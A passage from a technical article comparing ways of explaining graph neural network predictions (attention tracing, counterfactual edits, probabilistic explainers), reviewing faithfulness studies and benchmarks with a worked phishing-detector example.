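
Retraining makes the altered graphs familiar to the network, but a retrained network can also learn to use whatever evidence is left. Its accuracy therefore measures what information the subgraph contains, not what the original network relied on. Jiang and colleagues kept only the nodes with the largest gradients, tested the original network on the reduced graphs, and then trained a new network on them. For one model on a dataset of films, performance dropped clearly before retraining, then recovered and sometimes exceeded the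 original. The reduced graphs evidently contained enough information, but a network that does better than the original must be computing something different.

### Two meanings of removal

Even without distribution shift, "removing an edge" is ambiguous, because a program can delete the edge or only suppress its message. In the phishing example, cutting U off from D gave a score of 4.94 with deletion (the calculation with rescaling) and 0.89 with suppression (the calculation without it).

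Di Mauro and colleagues derive a formula for the difference at a node in the first layer, if the network sums its weighted messages:

difference = sum over the remaining neighbours of ( new weight − old weight ) × message

The removed neighbour contributes nothing either way, so it doesn't appear in the formula. D's only remaining neighbour is H, whose weight rises from 0.1 to 1, a difference of 0.9 × 10 = 9 at D. E receives 0.45 of this difference, or 4.05, so H, which was not removed, accounts for the whole gap between 4.94 and 0.89.

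They then tested whether the choice affects which explanations look best. They ranked edges in two ways using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the edges are gradually switched on. For one ranking, they switched edges on before the network computed its attention weights or other normalisation, so that these could adjust. For the other, they switched on only the messages. They then removed up to half of the edges in order of rank, once by deletion and once by suppression.

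In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking produced the larger change in output under the kind of removal that matched how it was built. The networks were GATv2 and GCN, and GCN weights messages by the number of edges at each node. In GIN, which sums messages without weights, deletion and suppression gave the same results, as the theory predicts.

An explainer can look more faithful than a rival because the evaluator removes edges in the way the explainer assumed. Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either suppression or deletion is the correct way to remove them. For attention paths, suppression is suited to measuring how much the path contributed to this prediction, while deletion is suited to finding out what the network would have done without those edges. A study should report both, since a path could do well on one and badly on the other.

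### Do attention scores predict the effect of an edge?

The most detailed evidence on attention comes from Shin and colleagues, who tested GATT, their method of adding up attention over all of an edge's routes to the target node. They used four citation networks and three networks of university web pages. In each, they picked 100 target nodes at random and scored every edge that could affect them. They set each edge's attention coefficient to 0, one at a time, and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original label fell.

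On the citation network Cora, the correlation between GATT scores and the loss of confidence was 0.847 for a two-layer GAT. Averaging an edge's attention over the layers gave only 0.176, and random scores gave about 0. So the attention weights in a GAT contain a lot of information about which edges matter, but the usual method of averaging them over the layers loses most of it.

The result for GATv2 is very different. The table shows the ordinary correlation, which is sensitive to a few edges with large effects, and the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the edges.

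| Dataset | GAT, ordinary | GAT, rank | GATv2, ordinary | GATv2, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.104 | 0.118 |
| Citeseer | 0.852 | 0.832 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Pubmed | 0.881 | 0.675 | 0.063 | −0.033 |
| Arxiv | 0.779 | 0.259 | 0.055 | 0.004 |

For GATv2, the scores are almost useless for estimating the size of an edge's effect. Even for GAT, the rank correlation is low on Arxiv, the largest of these networks, where GATT seems to identify a few very influential edges but not to rank the rest well.

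GAT may also be the exception. Shin and colleagues tested two versions of a third architecture, SuperGAT, on Cora and found ordinary correlations between 0.12 and 0.17. One version computes attention coefficients from the similarity of two nodes' representations. *EvoMail* also uses a similarity term, alongside its language-model score, so there is no strong reason to expect its weights to behave like GAT's.

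GATT did much better at predicting which edges would change the label. On Cora, its AUROC was 0.976 for GAT and 0.962 for GATv2. Shin and colleagues consider this the most important measure in practice. These results are compatible with the weak correlations, because the few edges that can change a label may all have high scores even if the other edges' scores are largely uninformative.

But few edges may have changed a label. On Pubmed with a two-layer GATv2, random scores had an AUROC of 0.13, far from the expected 0.5. If even three edges had changed a label, random scores would do that badly only about 1% of the time. GATT's AUROC of 0.997 in the same test is therefore probably based on only a few such edges.

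Some of the correlation could also arise from distance to the target alone. Edges near the target occur more often in the computation tree, so GATT tends to give them higher scores, and they also tend to have larger effects. When Shin and colleagues added up an edge's weights without multiplying them by the later ones, the correlation on Cora was still 0.771 with two layers, though it fell to 0.639 with three. Applying the GATT formula to equal weights would show how much of the correlation comes from the graph's structure and how much from attention, but Shin and colleagues don't report this comparison.

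### What does setting a coefficient to zero test?

Shin and colleagues set the coefficient to 0 instead of deleting the edge to avoid distribution shift. The softmax still produces weights that sum to 1, as it does in normal use. They say this reduces the edge's effect, but it does so only if the coefficient was positive.

A coefficient of 0 is not an attention weight of 0. The exponential of 0 is 1, so the neighbour still receives a share. In the first section's example, the URL, the sender and the earlier email had coefficients of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Subtracting 2 from all three would leave the attention weights unchanged, because a softmax depends only on the differences. Yet it changes the result of the test:

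| Neighbour | Original weight | Weight after zeroing its coefficient | The same, if all coefficients start 2 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Sender | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.51 |
| Earlier email | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

With the original coefficients, the earlier email's coefficient is already 0, so zeroing it changes nothing, and its edge would appear not to matter whatever its message contained. With the lower coefficients, zeroing increases every weight. Giving more weight to a neighbour that supports the prediction should raise the network's confidence, so under this test its edge would count as evidence against the label.

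This could also contribute to the gap between GAT and GATv2. In GAT, the last step in computing a coefficient is LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values, so setting them to 0 usually changes little. In GATv2, the last step is a weighted sum, which can be strongly negative, and setting such a coefficient to 0 could increase the edge's weight a lot. Shin and colleagues' explanation, GAT's static attention, could also be right. Repeating the experiment with the edge's message suppressed would help distinguish these explanations, because suppression doesn't depend on the coefficient's sign.

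In either case, the experiment disturbs every use of an edge throughout the computation tree, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one path. Even when the correlation across edges is high, a greedy trace can still follow a wrong edge.

### Recovering a planted path

The Infection benchmark comes closer to testing paths. It resembles the task that He and colleagues used for their path search, in which a network predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected one. The planted explanation is the shortest path between the two. Shin and colleagues used only nodes with a single shortest path, 974 of them for the three-layer networks. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the edges on the path from the others:

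| Method | AUROC for GAT | AUROC for GATv2 |
|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.998 | 0.863 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 0.879 | 0.472 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.947 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.927 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.717 | 0.818 |
| Random | 0.481 | 0.500 |

GATT did best on both networks, even though it needs no training or gradients. This is the strongest result for attention as an explanation. With GATv2, however, the simple average was slightly worse than random.

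GATv2 had the weaker result even though it was the more accurate network, classifying 99.9% of the test nodes correctly compared with 92.7% for GAT. To get the distance right this often, it must be using information about infected nodes, but its attention weights show the route less clearly. The information may instead be in the messages themselves, since a layer can give a message an ordinary share of attention and then transform it strongly.

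A second benchmark, BA-Shapes, attaches small house-shaped patterns to a random graph, and the edges of each house are the planted explanation. GATT scored about 0.96 for both networks, almost the same as a plain gradient. The best method, FastDnX, scored 0.99. Shin and colleagues observed that GATT favoured the edges of the house that were closest to the target. This lowers its score, but the network may not need the whole house to classify a node, so the planted explanation may include edges the network never used.

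A greedy trace can miss the true path even when the AUROC is close to 1. Suppose the true path has three edges and there are 20 other edges nearby, which gives 60 pairs of a true edge and another edge. If the scores rank only one pair in the wrong order, the AUROC is 59/60, or 0.983. But if both edges in that pair lead into the target, the trace leaves the true path at the first step and may find none of it.

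The trace also uses the raw attention weights at each layer, not the GATT scores. One could test it directly on the same benchmark by tracing a path from each of the 974 nodes and measuring its edit distance from the true path.

### Attention over meta-paths

Jiang and colleagues studied a coarser kind of attention in Wang and colleagues' heterogeneous graph attention network (HAN). HAN computes a separate representation of a node for each meta-path, a kind of connection such as a shared actor or a shared director between films. It then combines these representations using an attention weight for each meta-path. People often take these weights to show which kind of connection matters most.

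To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained HAN 100 times on each of three datasets, each time from a different random starting point. For each trained network, they recorded the attention weight of a meta-path and a gradient-based measure of its importance. They did the same for HAN-GCN, which has no attention between the nodes within a meta-path. The table shows the rank correlation between attention and importance across the 100 runs.

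| Dataset | HAN | HAN-GCN |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 0.872 | 0.961 |
| ACM (papers) | 0.618 | 0.562 |
| DBLP (authors) | 0.069 | 0.793 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant except the 0.069 for HAN on DBLP. Jiang and colleagues suggest that attention within a meta-path can partly make up for attention between meta-paths. A meta-path that HAN gives little weight may still matter if HAN picks out its most useful neighbours. This would help explain why the correlation on DBLP is much higher without attention within meta-paths, although on ACM it is slightly lower.

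The correlations compare runs with one another rather than meta-paths within a run, so they don't show whether the meta-path with the most attention is also the most important. Suppose the attention weight of the shared-actor meta-path is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in three runs, while its share of the importance is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The rank correlation is perfect, yet the meta-path with the most attention is the less important one in every run. Conversely, if attention and importance were both close to 0.9 in every run, small random differences could give a correlation near 0 even though both measures ranked the same meta-path first.

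Part of the agreement also comes from HAN's design. HAN takes an attention-weighted sum of the meta-paths' representations. Backpropagation through this sum multiplies the gradients by the same weights, so a meta-path with more attention tends to have larger gradients. A positive correlation is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it would be with an independent measure, and the lack of a positive correlation for HAN on DBLP is more surprising.

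Each dataset has only two meta-paths, and their weights sum to 1, so there is just one number to compare. Jiang and colleagues also stress that their measure shows consistency between attention and another explainer, not correctness. A better test would switch off each meta-path and record the change in the prediction. They describe such a measure but use gradients for the correlations they report.

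On ACM and DBLP, forcing all the attention onto the better meta-path preserved nearly all of the network's performance, while forcing it onto the other lowered performance substantially. On IMDB, HAN-GCN put almost all its attention on one meta-path but did better when forced to weigh both equally. The weights may still accurately reflect the network's reliance on one meta-path, so this result isn't evidence that the attention was unfaithful.

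### Do explainers beat random masks?

The gradients used as the reference need checking too. Jiang and colleagues tested several explainers against random masks of the same type and sparsity. The table gives some of their results for HAN, with the explainer's figure before the slash and the random mask's after it. "Kept" is the percentage of predictions that stay the same when only the explanation is kept, and "removed" is the percentage that change when it is removed. Higher is better for both.

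| Explainer | ACM, kept | DBLP, kept | IMDB, kept | ACM, removed | DBLP, removed | IMDB, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xPath | 81.6 / 87.6 | 93.0 / 96.0 | 63.6 / 66.2 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 2.8 / 1.0 | 8.8 / 8.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 88.2 / 85.8 | 95.6 / 78.4 | 68.8 / 56.8 | 2.6 / 3.0 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 7.2 / 14.2 |
| PGM-Explainer | 95.4 / 89.2 | 95.0 / 82.0 | 79.4 / 63.4 | 15.6 / 3.8 | 4.2 / 2.0 | 27.6 / 11.0 |

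Random masks preserve most predictions, so a high "kept" figure alone is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. xPath's 93.0% on DBLP is unimpressive compared with the random result. PGM-Explainer beats its random masks in every comparison. GNNExplainer beats random masks when its explanations are kept, as its training objective would suggest, but not when they are removed.

The xPath result is the most relevant here because xPath returns paths and tests each one by blocking it. Its explanations still preserved fewer predictions than random edges did, which is consistent with xPath searching for necessary paths rather than sufficient ones. The comparison may be unfair, since Jiang and colleagues converted every explanation into a mask of fixed sparsity and removed edges from one meta-path at a time, whereas xPath blocks a path while preserving the other routes through the same nodes.

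The plain gradient explainer was usually strong, but for HAN-GCN on DBLP it barely did better than random selection. Keeping the nodes with the largest gradients preserved 93.6% of predictions, the same as keeping random nodes, and removing them changed 7.2%, compared with 6.4% for random nodes. Attention in this network had a correlation of 0.793 with gradient importance, but this agreement is weak evidence that attention is faithful because the gradients themselves did so poorly.

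None of these experiments tests a traced path. HAN's attention weights apply to types of connection, so a reliable weight for "films that share a director" would not show which film or director led to a prediction.

### A direct test of traced paths

Two studies come close to the missing test of whether attention paths are faithful. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) describes a graph attention network (GAT) whose nodes represent regions of an image. Removing nodes in order of their outgoing attention, from highest to lowest, reduced the network's confidence about five times as much as removing them in random order. Removing the nodes with the least attention first had even less effect than random removal. This is good evidence that attention separated important from unimportant nodes in that network, but it doesn't test paths,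 because the high-attention nodes need not form one.

*S-Path-RAG* (2026) does define a test for single paths, in a system that gives a language model several paths from a knowledge graph to help it answer a question:

effect of a path = log P( answer | all selected paths ) − log P( answer | all selected paths except this one )

Leaving out a single path works well when the paths are separate inputs. In a graph neural network, however, paths share nodes and edges, so it is less obvious how to leave out just one.

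Deleting all the edges on a path also cuts off other paths, so it doesn't isolate that path's effect. In the phishing example, the paths E, D, U and E, D, H get the same removal score, so the test can't show which of them mattered. xPath avoids this by giving E a version of D without U's message. A test can do the same but keep H's attention weight at 0.1, which avoids the jump to 4.94. In a deeper network, the program carries the altered version along the path, layer by layer, to the target.

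The table shows the results of deletion and blocking on the phishing example, along with the earlier scores for each path kept alone. Deletion rescales the remaining weights, while blocking leaves them unchanged.

| Path | Score after deleting its edges | Score after blocking only this path | Score with this path alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, S, M1 (greedy) | 1.9 | 1.515 | −1 |
| E, D, U (largest product) | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1 |
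| E, D, H | 0.8 | 0.845 | 10 |
| E, S, M2, or E, S, M3 | 1.9 | 0.965 | 2 |

Blocking the greedy path raises the score by 0.22, while blocking one of the other four lowers it by 0.38 on average. Here, then, an analyst would do better to pick a path at random. We chose the numbers in this example to show how tracing can fail, so it says nothing about how often this happens in real networks. A full experiment could find out as follows:

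1. Choose a large sample of target nodes, including wrong predictions as well as right ones.
2. For each target, trace the greedy path and use the exact search to find the path with the largest product of attention weights.
3. Draw perhaps 100 random paths of the same length. In a heterogeneous graph, they should also have the same sequence of node types, so that the test doesn't just compare URLs with senders.
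4. Block each path separately and record the fall in the probability of the original label. Do this once with the original attention weights and once with recomputed ones.
5. Keep each path alone and record the fall again.
6. Run the network on the target with no neighbours at all.

The last step matters a lot for a detector such as *EvoMail*, which also uses the email's own text. If the text is enough for the network to flag the email, it will still flag it whichever path the experiment keeps, so every path would pass the retention test, including the random ones. It is more useful to measure how much a path adds to the prediction the network makes without any neighbours.

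Researchers also need to choose in advance how to draw random paths, because different valid methods can give slightly different baselines. In the phishing example, three of the five paths go through the sender, so a uniform draw from the five picks one of these 60% of the time. Choosing a random neighbour at each step would go through the sender only 50% of the time.

If greedy paths beat random ones and do as well as the paths with the largest product of attention weights, little is lost by using greedy search. If only the paths with the largest product beat random ones, the weights are informative but greedy search uses them poorly, and an exact search would fix this with little extra computation. If neither kind beats random paths, a better search through the same weights won't help, and the explanation also needs to take the messages into account.

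## How do the three kinds of explanation compare, and which suits which purpose?

In the phishing example, the three methods gave different explanations of the same flag: a greedy path, a choice of two deletions, and four sufficient paths. The explanations differ largely because the methods are used to answer different questions.

| | Attention tracing | Counterfactual search | Probabilistic methods |
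|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which edge had the most attention at each step back from the target? | What is the smallest change to the graph that changes the label? | Which edges or subgraphs support the prediction, and with what probability? |
| Result | One path | A set of edits | Edge probabilities, sampled subgraphs or a dependence model |
| Access needed | Attention weights at every layer | Predictions, usually also gradients | Predictions, usually also gradients or node representations |
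| Extra runs of the network | None | One for each edit or round of the search | Many for each prediction, or many in training and few afterwards |
| Guarantee | Each step has the largest weight at its node | The edits change the label | Usually none after a limited search |
| Is the answer unique? | Yes, apart from ties and settings | Often not | It can include several answers, but may vary between runs |
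| Typical failure | It follows an edge with little effect, or the opposite effect | It finds no change, or an unrealistic one | It loses track of which edges belong together |

Tracing shows how the network distributed its attention over the original graph, while counterfactual and probabilistic methods examine how the network responds to altered graphs. Those altered graphs may differ from the training distribution, but using them lets these methods measure effects on the prediction, which tracing does not do.

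A set of edits or a sampled subgraph can include clues that reach the email through different neighbours, which a single path can't.

In practice, the choice often depends on how much access the user has to the model. An outside auditor who can only submit graphs to a detector and see its predictions could use PGM-Explainer or RACE's search over edge types, but couldn't trace attention.

Extra runs can add a lot of time. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that SubgraphX, which searches through many candidate subgraphs, took about 26.5 hours to explain 435 molecules, or nearly four minutes each.

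A counterfactual explanation has the most useful guarantee, because anyone with access to the network can run it on the edited graph and confirm that the label changes. Only an exhaustive search can guarantee that no smaller edit would also change it. The accuracy of GFlowExplainer's probabilities depends on how well it was trained.

Tracing gives the same path every time if the threshold and the treatment of attention heads stay the same.

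### Three answers for one email

The table below shows the results of the same two tests for every answer, with the weights rescaled after each deletion. The edge from the domain (D) to the email (E) has no effect when it is the only edge kept, because D has no starting value. The edge from the host (H) to D also has no effect on its own, because H can't reach E without the edge from D to E.

| Answer | Does removing it change the label? | Does it preserve the label alone? |
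|---|---|---|
| Greedy path: E, sender (S), earlier email M1 | No | No |
| Edge from D to E | Yes | No |
| Edge from H to D | Yes | No |
| Path E, D, H, or path E, D, URL (U) | Yes | Yes |
| Path E, S, M2, or path E, S, M3 | No | Yes |

Only the greedy path is neither sufficient nor necessary. It correctly shows where the high-attention edges lead, but it doesn't explain why the network flagged the email.

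The other answers are compatible with one another but easy to misread. The flag can disappear when one of the four sufficient paths is lost. Deleting the edge from H to D changes the label, although the paths from U, M2 and M3 remain. Each of those three is sufficient only when the others and M1, whose negative value lowers the combined score, are absent.

### A benchmark with factual and counterfactual explainers

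Kosan and colleagues tested seven factual and four counterfactual explainers under one protocol. Factual explainers, such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, look for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. RCExplainer and CF² belong to both groups because a setting can shift their aim from preserving the prediction to changing it. Most of the tests used a GCN, and none involved attention tracing.

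The benchmark scores factual and counterfactual explainers by the share of predictions that stay the same when the model runs on the graph the explainer returns. A factual explainer should score high and a counterfactual explainer low, so the results don't rank one group against the other.

No factual explainer did best on every dataset. RCExplainer did very well on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, but poorly on IMDB-B, which records who has acted with whom. Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer or GNNExplainer overall.

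Kosan and colleagues also ran each explainer three times on the same network with different random starting points, asking for ten edges each time. On IMDB-B, the edges shared by two runs of GNNExplainer made up only about 18% of all the edges that either run chose, compared with 70% to 75% for RCExplainer. At 18%, two explanations typically had about three of their ten edges in common. GNNExplainer's explanations still preserved predictions about equally well from run to run, and they conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist. This is a good reason to show more than one subgraph, though rerunning an unstable explainer doesn't give the alternatives meaningful probabilities.

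For counterfactual explainers, it is easier to read the results as the share of labels changed:

| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| Mutagenicity | 60% | 50% | Out of memory |
| AIDS | 9% | 2% | 16% |
| PROTEINS | 4% | 0% | Out of memory |
| IMDB-B | 28% | 19% | 4% |
| ogbg-molhiv | 10% | 4% | Out of memory |

RCExplainer needed only about one edit when it succeeded, but it failed on at least 90% of the graphs in three of the six datasets. CLEAR, which generates a whole new graph, changed more labels on the AIDS dataset but made about 165 edits per graph.

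Many of the edits were also unrealistic. A molecule rarely consists of separate pieces, so Kosan and colleagues counted how many of the edited molecules were still connected. They expected about 233 connected molecules for RCExplainer on Mutagenicity but found 70, and they expected about 207 for CF² but found none.

### Why do the rankings change?

Different networks can learn different rules from the same data. With a GCN on IMDB-B, RCExplainer changed 28% of labels and CLEAR changed 4%. With a GIN, CLEAR changed 78% and RCExplainer 46%. However, CLEAR made about 475 edits per graph, while the average graph in this dataset has about 97 edges. As *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out, more edits make a change of label more likely, so success rates mean little without the number of edits.

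The ranking of explainers can also reverse from one dataset to another. De Sanctis and colleagues compared explainers on Fingerprint and MSRC, two datasets of graphs made from images. CLEAR changed 73% of labels on Fingerprint and 24% on MSRC, while CF² changed 25% and 91%. A baseline that makes random edits changed 0.1% on Fingerprint but 96% on MSRC, so CF²'s 91% on MSRC is little evidence that its search is effective.

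The results also depend on the methods' settings. The original study of CF² found that it beat CF-GNNExplainer, but Kosan and colleagues found the reverse when they set CF² to look only for counterfactuals. This setting should have helped CF², and they suggest it didn't because the penalty on explanation size dominated the objective. Their ranking also depends on the measure. On BA-Shapes, the dataset with planted houses, CF² changed more labels than CF-GNNExplainer (75% against 63%) but needed about three times as many edits.

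In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at what the networks had learned. They tested 12 explainers on eight architectures and six artificial datasets, and kept only networks with a training accuracy of at least 95%. None of the explainers traces attention or searches for counterfactuals, and GAT reached the required accuracy on only two datasets. The study is therefore more useful for understanding why rankings change than for choosing among the three approaches.

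GIN was the hardest architecture to explain in graph classification but had the most faithful explanations in node classification. Explainers that score edges did better on graph classification, and those that score nodes did better on node classification. A ranking based on molecules may therefore not apply to a detector that classifies email nodes.

One cause is what Longa and colleagues call laziness. In one dataset, graphs in class 1 contain both a house and a grid, and graphs in class 0 contain only one of them. A network can learn to recognise the combination and assign everything else to class 0. Explanations for class 0 that highlighted the expected pattern had low fidelity, because the network's prediction depended on the absence of the combination. Similarly, a phishing detector might learn only signs of phishing and classify all other emails as legitimate. An explainer would still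 highlight some edges for an email classified as legitimate, although the network had no positive evidence for that classification.

The planted explanation may also differ from what the network needs. One dataset marks a grid of nine nodes as the correct explanation, although a single square is enough to tell the classes apart. In another, the network has to count star-shaped patterns. When Longa and colleagues gave the networks only the stars, without the surrounding random graph, every network predicted the class with three or four stars, even when there was only one star, so the planted explanation would have failed a sufficiency test.

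More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* covers explainers that can add edges as well as delete them and calls for more standardised benchmarks.

### Testing whether an edge has an effect

Deleting the edge from H to D only just changes the email's label, so a small difference elsewhere in the graph could cancel the effect. *CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a statistical test for this kind of problem. The program makes several copies of a graph, each with a few random changes to its edges. For each copy, it measures how strongly the network's output supports the original label, with and without the edge under test. It then computes

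T = | average with the edge − average without the edge |

Next, the program pools all the measurements, shuffles them many times, and splits them into two equal groups each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two groups' averages differ by at least T. CastX keeps the edge if the p-value is below 0.1 and otherwise removes it.

In an example from chemistry, removing a carbon-carbon bond had an estimated effect of 0.35 in a single molecule, but the average effect across similar molecules was only 0.03, with a p-value of 0.5. Yu and colleagues conclude that the bond is irrelevant and that the single molecule was misleading. However, their test measures whether an effect holds across similar graphs, and the bond may well have mattered for the original prediction. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same graph, so the effect in that molecule is not due to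 chance.

The number of copies also limits how small the p-value can be. With three copies, there are 20 ways to split the six measurements, and at least two give a difference as large as T. The exact p-value therefore can't fall below 0.1, so no edge could pass. With four copies, it can fall to about 0.03.

Shuffling all the measurements together also ignores which two came from the same copy. Suppose five copies support the label with strengths of 0.95, 0.75, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.15, and removing an edge lowers each by exactly 0.1. The p-value is still about 0.69 because the copies differ so much. Swapping the two measurements only within each copy would give 0.06. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that an edge is irrelevant, yet CastX removes edges on that basis.

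The test may also let through edges that have no effect. If a graph has 100 such edges, about ten could pass a threshold of 0.1 by chance, and Yu and colleagues don't describe a correction for testing many edges.

One experiment measured how often the network's prediction stayed the same when between 10% and 100% of the explanation was kept. CastX had the best average on all three datasets, at 0.95, 0.55 and 0.92. A version that measured effects on the original graph alone scored 0.93, 0.52 and 0.90, so using several copies of the graph helped a little. This comparison doesn't show how much the statistical test contributed.

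### An analyst, a sender and a developer

An analyst triaging phishing alerts has to decide quickly what to check, and a path gives a specific place to start, such as a domain or an earlier email. But an analyst who followed the greedy path in the example would open M1, find a harmless message, and perhaps dismiss the alert. A minimal deletion would point to the domain, which is more useful, but it leaves out evidence that isn't needed to change the label. A set of sufficient paths would also list M2 and M3, which are worth checking if the domain is harmless, but the set takes longer to read, and an analyst with hundreds of alerts may not have the time. A single path that has passed a removal test is probably the best default, with the alternatives available on request.

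Suppose a small company discovers that the filter blocks its invoices. A path might show the company what the filter associated with the invoice, but not whether correcting it would help. A minimal change shows that the filter would have let the invoice through without the link to this domain. The company can act on this by removing the link, whereas it may have no control over the domain's host. The explanation still doesn't establish that the filter was right to treat the domain as suspicious, which the company may want to dispute. A distribution could reveal other evidence to dispute but, as the example shows, not how much of it the company has to refute. Since the same information also helps real phishers, it may be safer to give it to a human reviewer than to the sender.

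The smallest edit may not be the most helpful. For one molecule, RCExplainer changed the label by deleting a single bond, while CF² made three edits that removed a whole chemical group known to cause mutations. Kosan and colleagues consulted chemists, who preferred the larger edit. This evidence is informal and covers only one molecule, but an email sender might also prefer "remove this link and its tracking image" to a smaller change that makes no sense alone.

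A developer debugging the detector needs to find patterns across many predictions. Tracing paths takes so little computation that the developer can do it for every email, and a mail server that appears in thousands of paths is worth investigating, although GAT's static attention can also cause such repetition. Counterfactual edits show which small changes to the graph would flip a prediction, including links that an attacker could add. Sampled subgraphs, unlike edge probabilities, can help show whether the detector relies on one clue or could use any of several.

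For large numbers of graphs, Kosan and colleagues recommend explainers that can be trained once and reused on new cases, such as RCExplainer. For counterfactual explanations of single nodes, such as emails in a larger graph, they recommend CF-GNNExplainer. Developers should also compare any explainer with random edits on their own detector, because a ranking from another dataset may not hold there.

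### Combining the methods

The methods work well in sequence, because tracing can suggest candidate paths with little compute, and we can then test them by altering the graph. The program could start with the few paths that have the largest products of attention weights, rather than only the greedy path.

The program can use gradients to rule out some bad candidates before any further runs. He and colleagues prove that in a network without nonlinear functions, an edge's gradient at a given layer equals the change in output from removing its message there. In the phishing example with fixed attention weights, one backward pass therefore gives the exact effect of suppressing each edge. It shows that the edge from M1 to S counts against the flag, so the program can drop the greedy path. In a real network, the gradients only approximate these effects.

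The next candidate is the path from U, which has the largest product of weights. It passes both tests, but testing its two edges separately shows that deleting the edge from U to D raises the score. The path passed the removal test because of the link to the domain, so the explanation shouldn't attribute the score to the URL.

The path from H also passes both tests, and deleting any one of its edges changes the label. The program could now report, "The email links to a domain with a suspicious host. Without this link, the score would be 0.8, below the threshold of 0.9." Checking both paths takes seven runs of the network, including those for the separate deletions.

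Passing both tests is not very hard here, since two of the five paths do and a random choice would therefore succeed 40% of the time. The more candidates a program tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck, so its success rate needs to be compared with that of random paths. If no candidate passes, the program should report that to the analyst instead of showing the path with the most attention.
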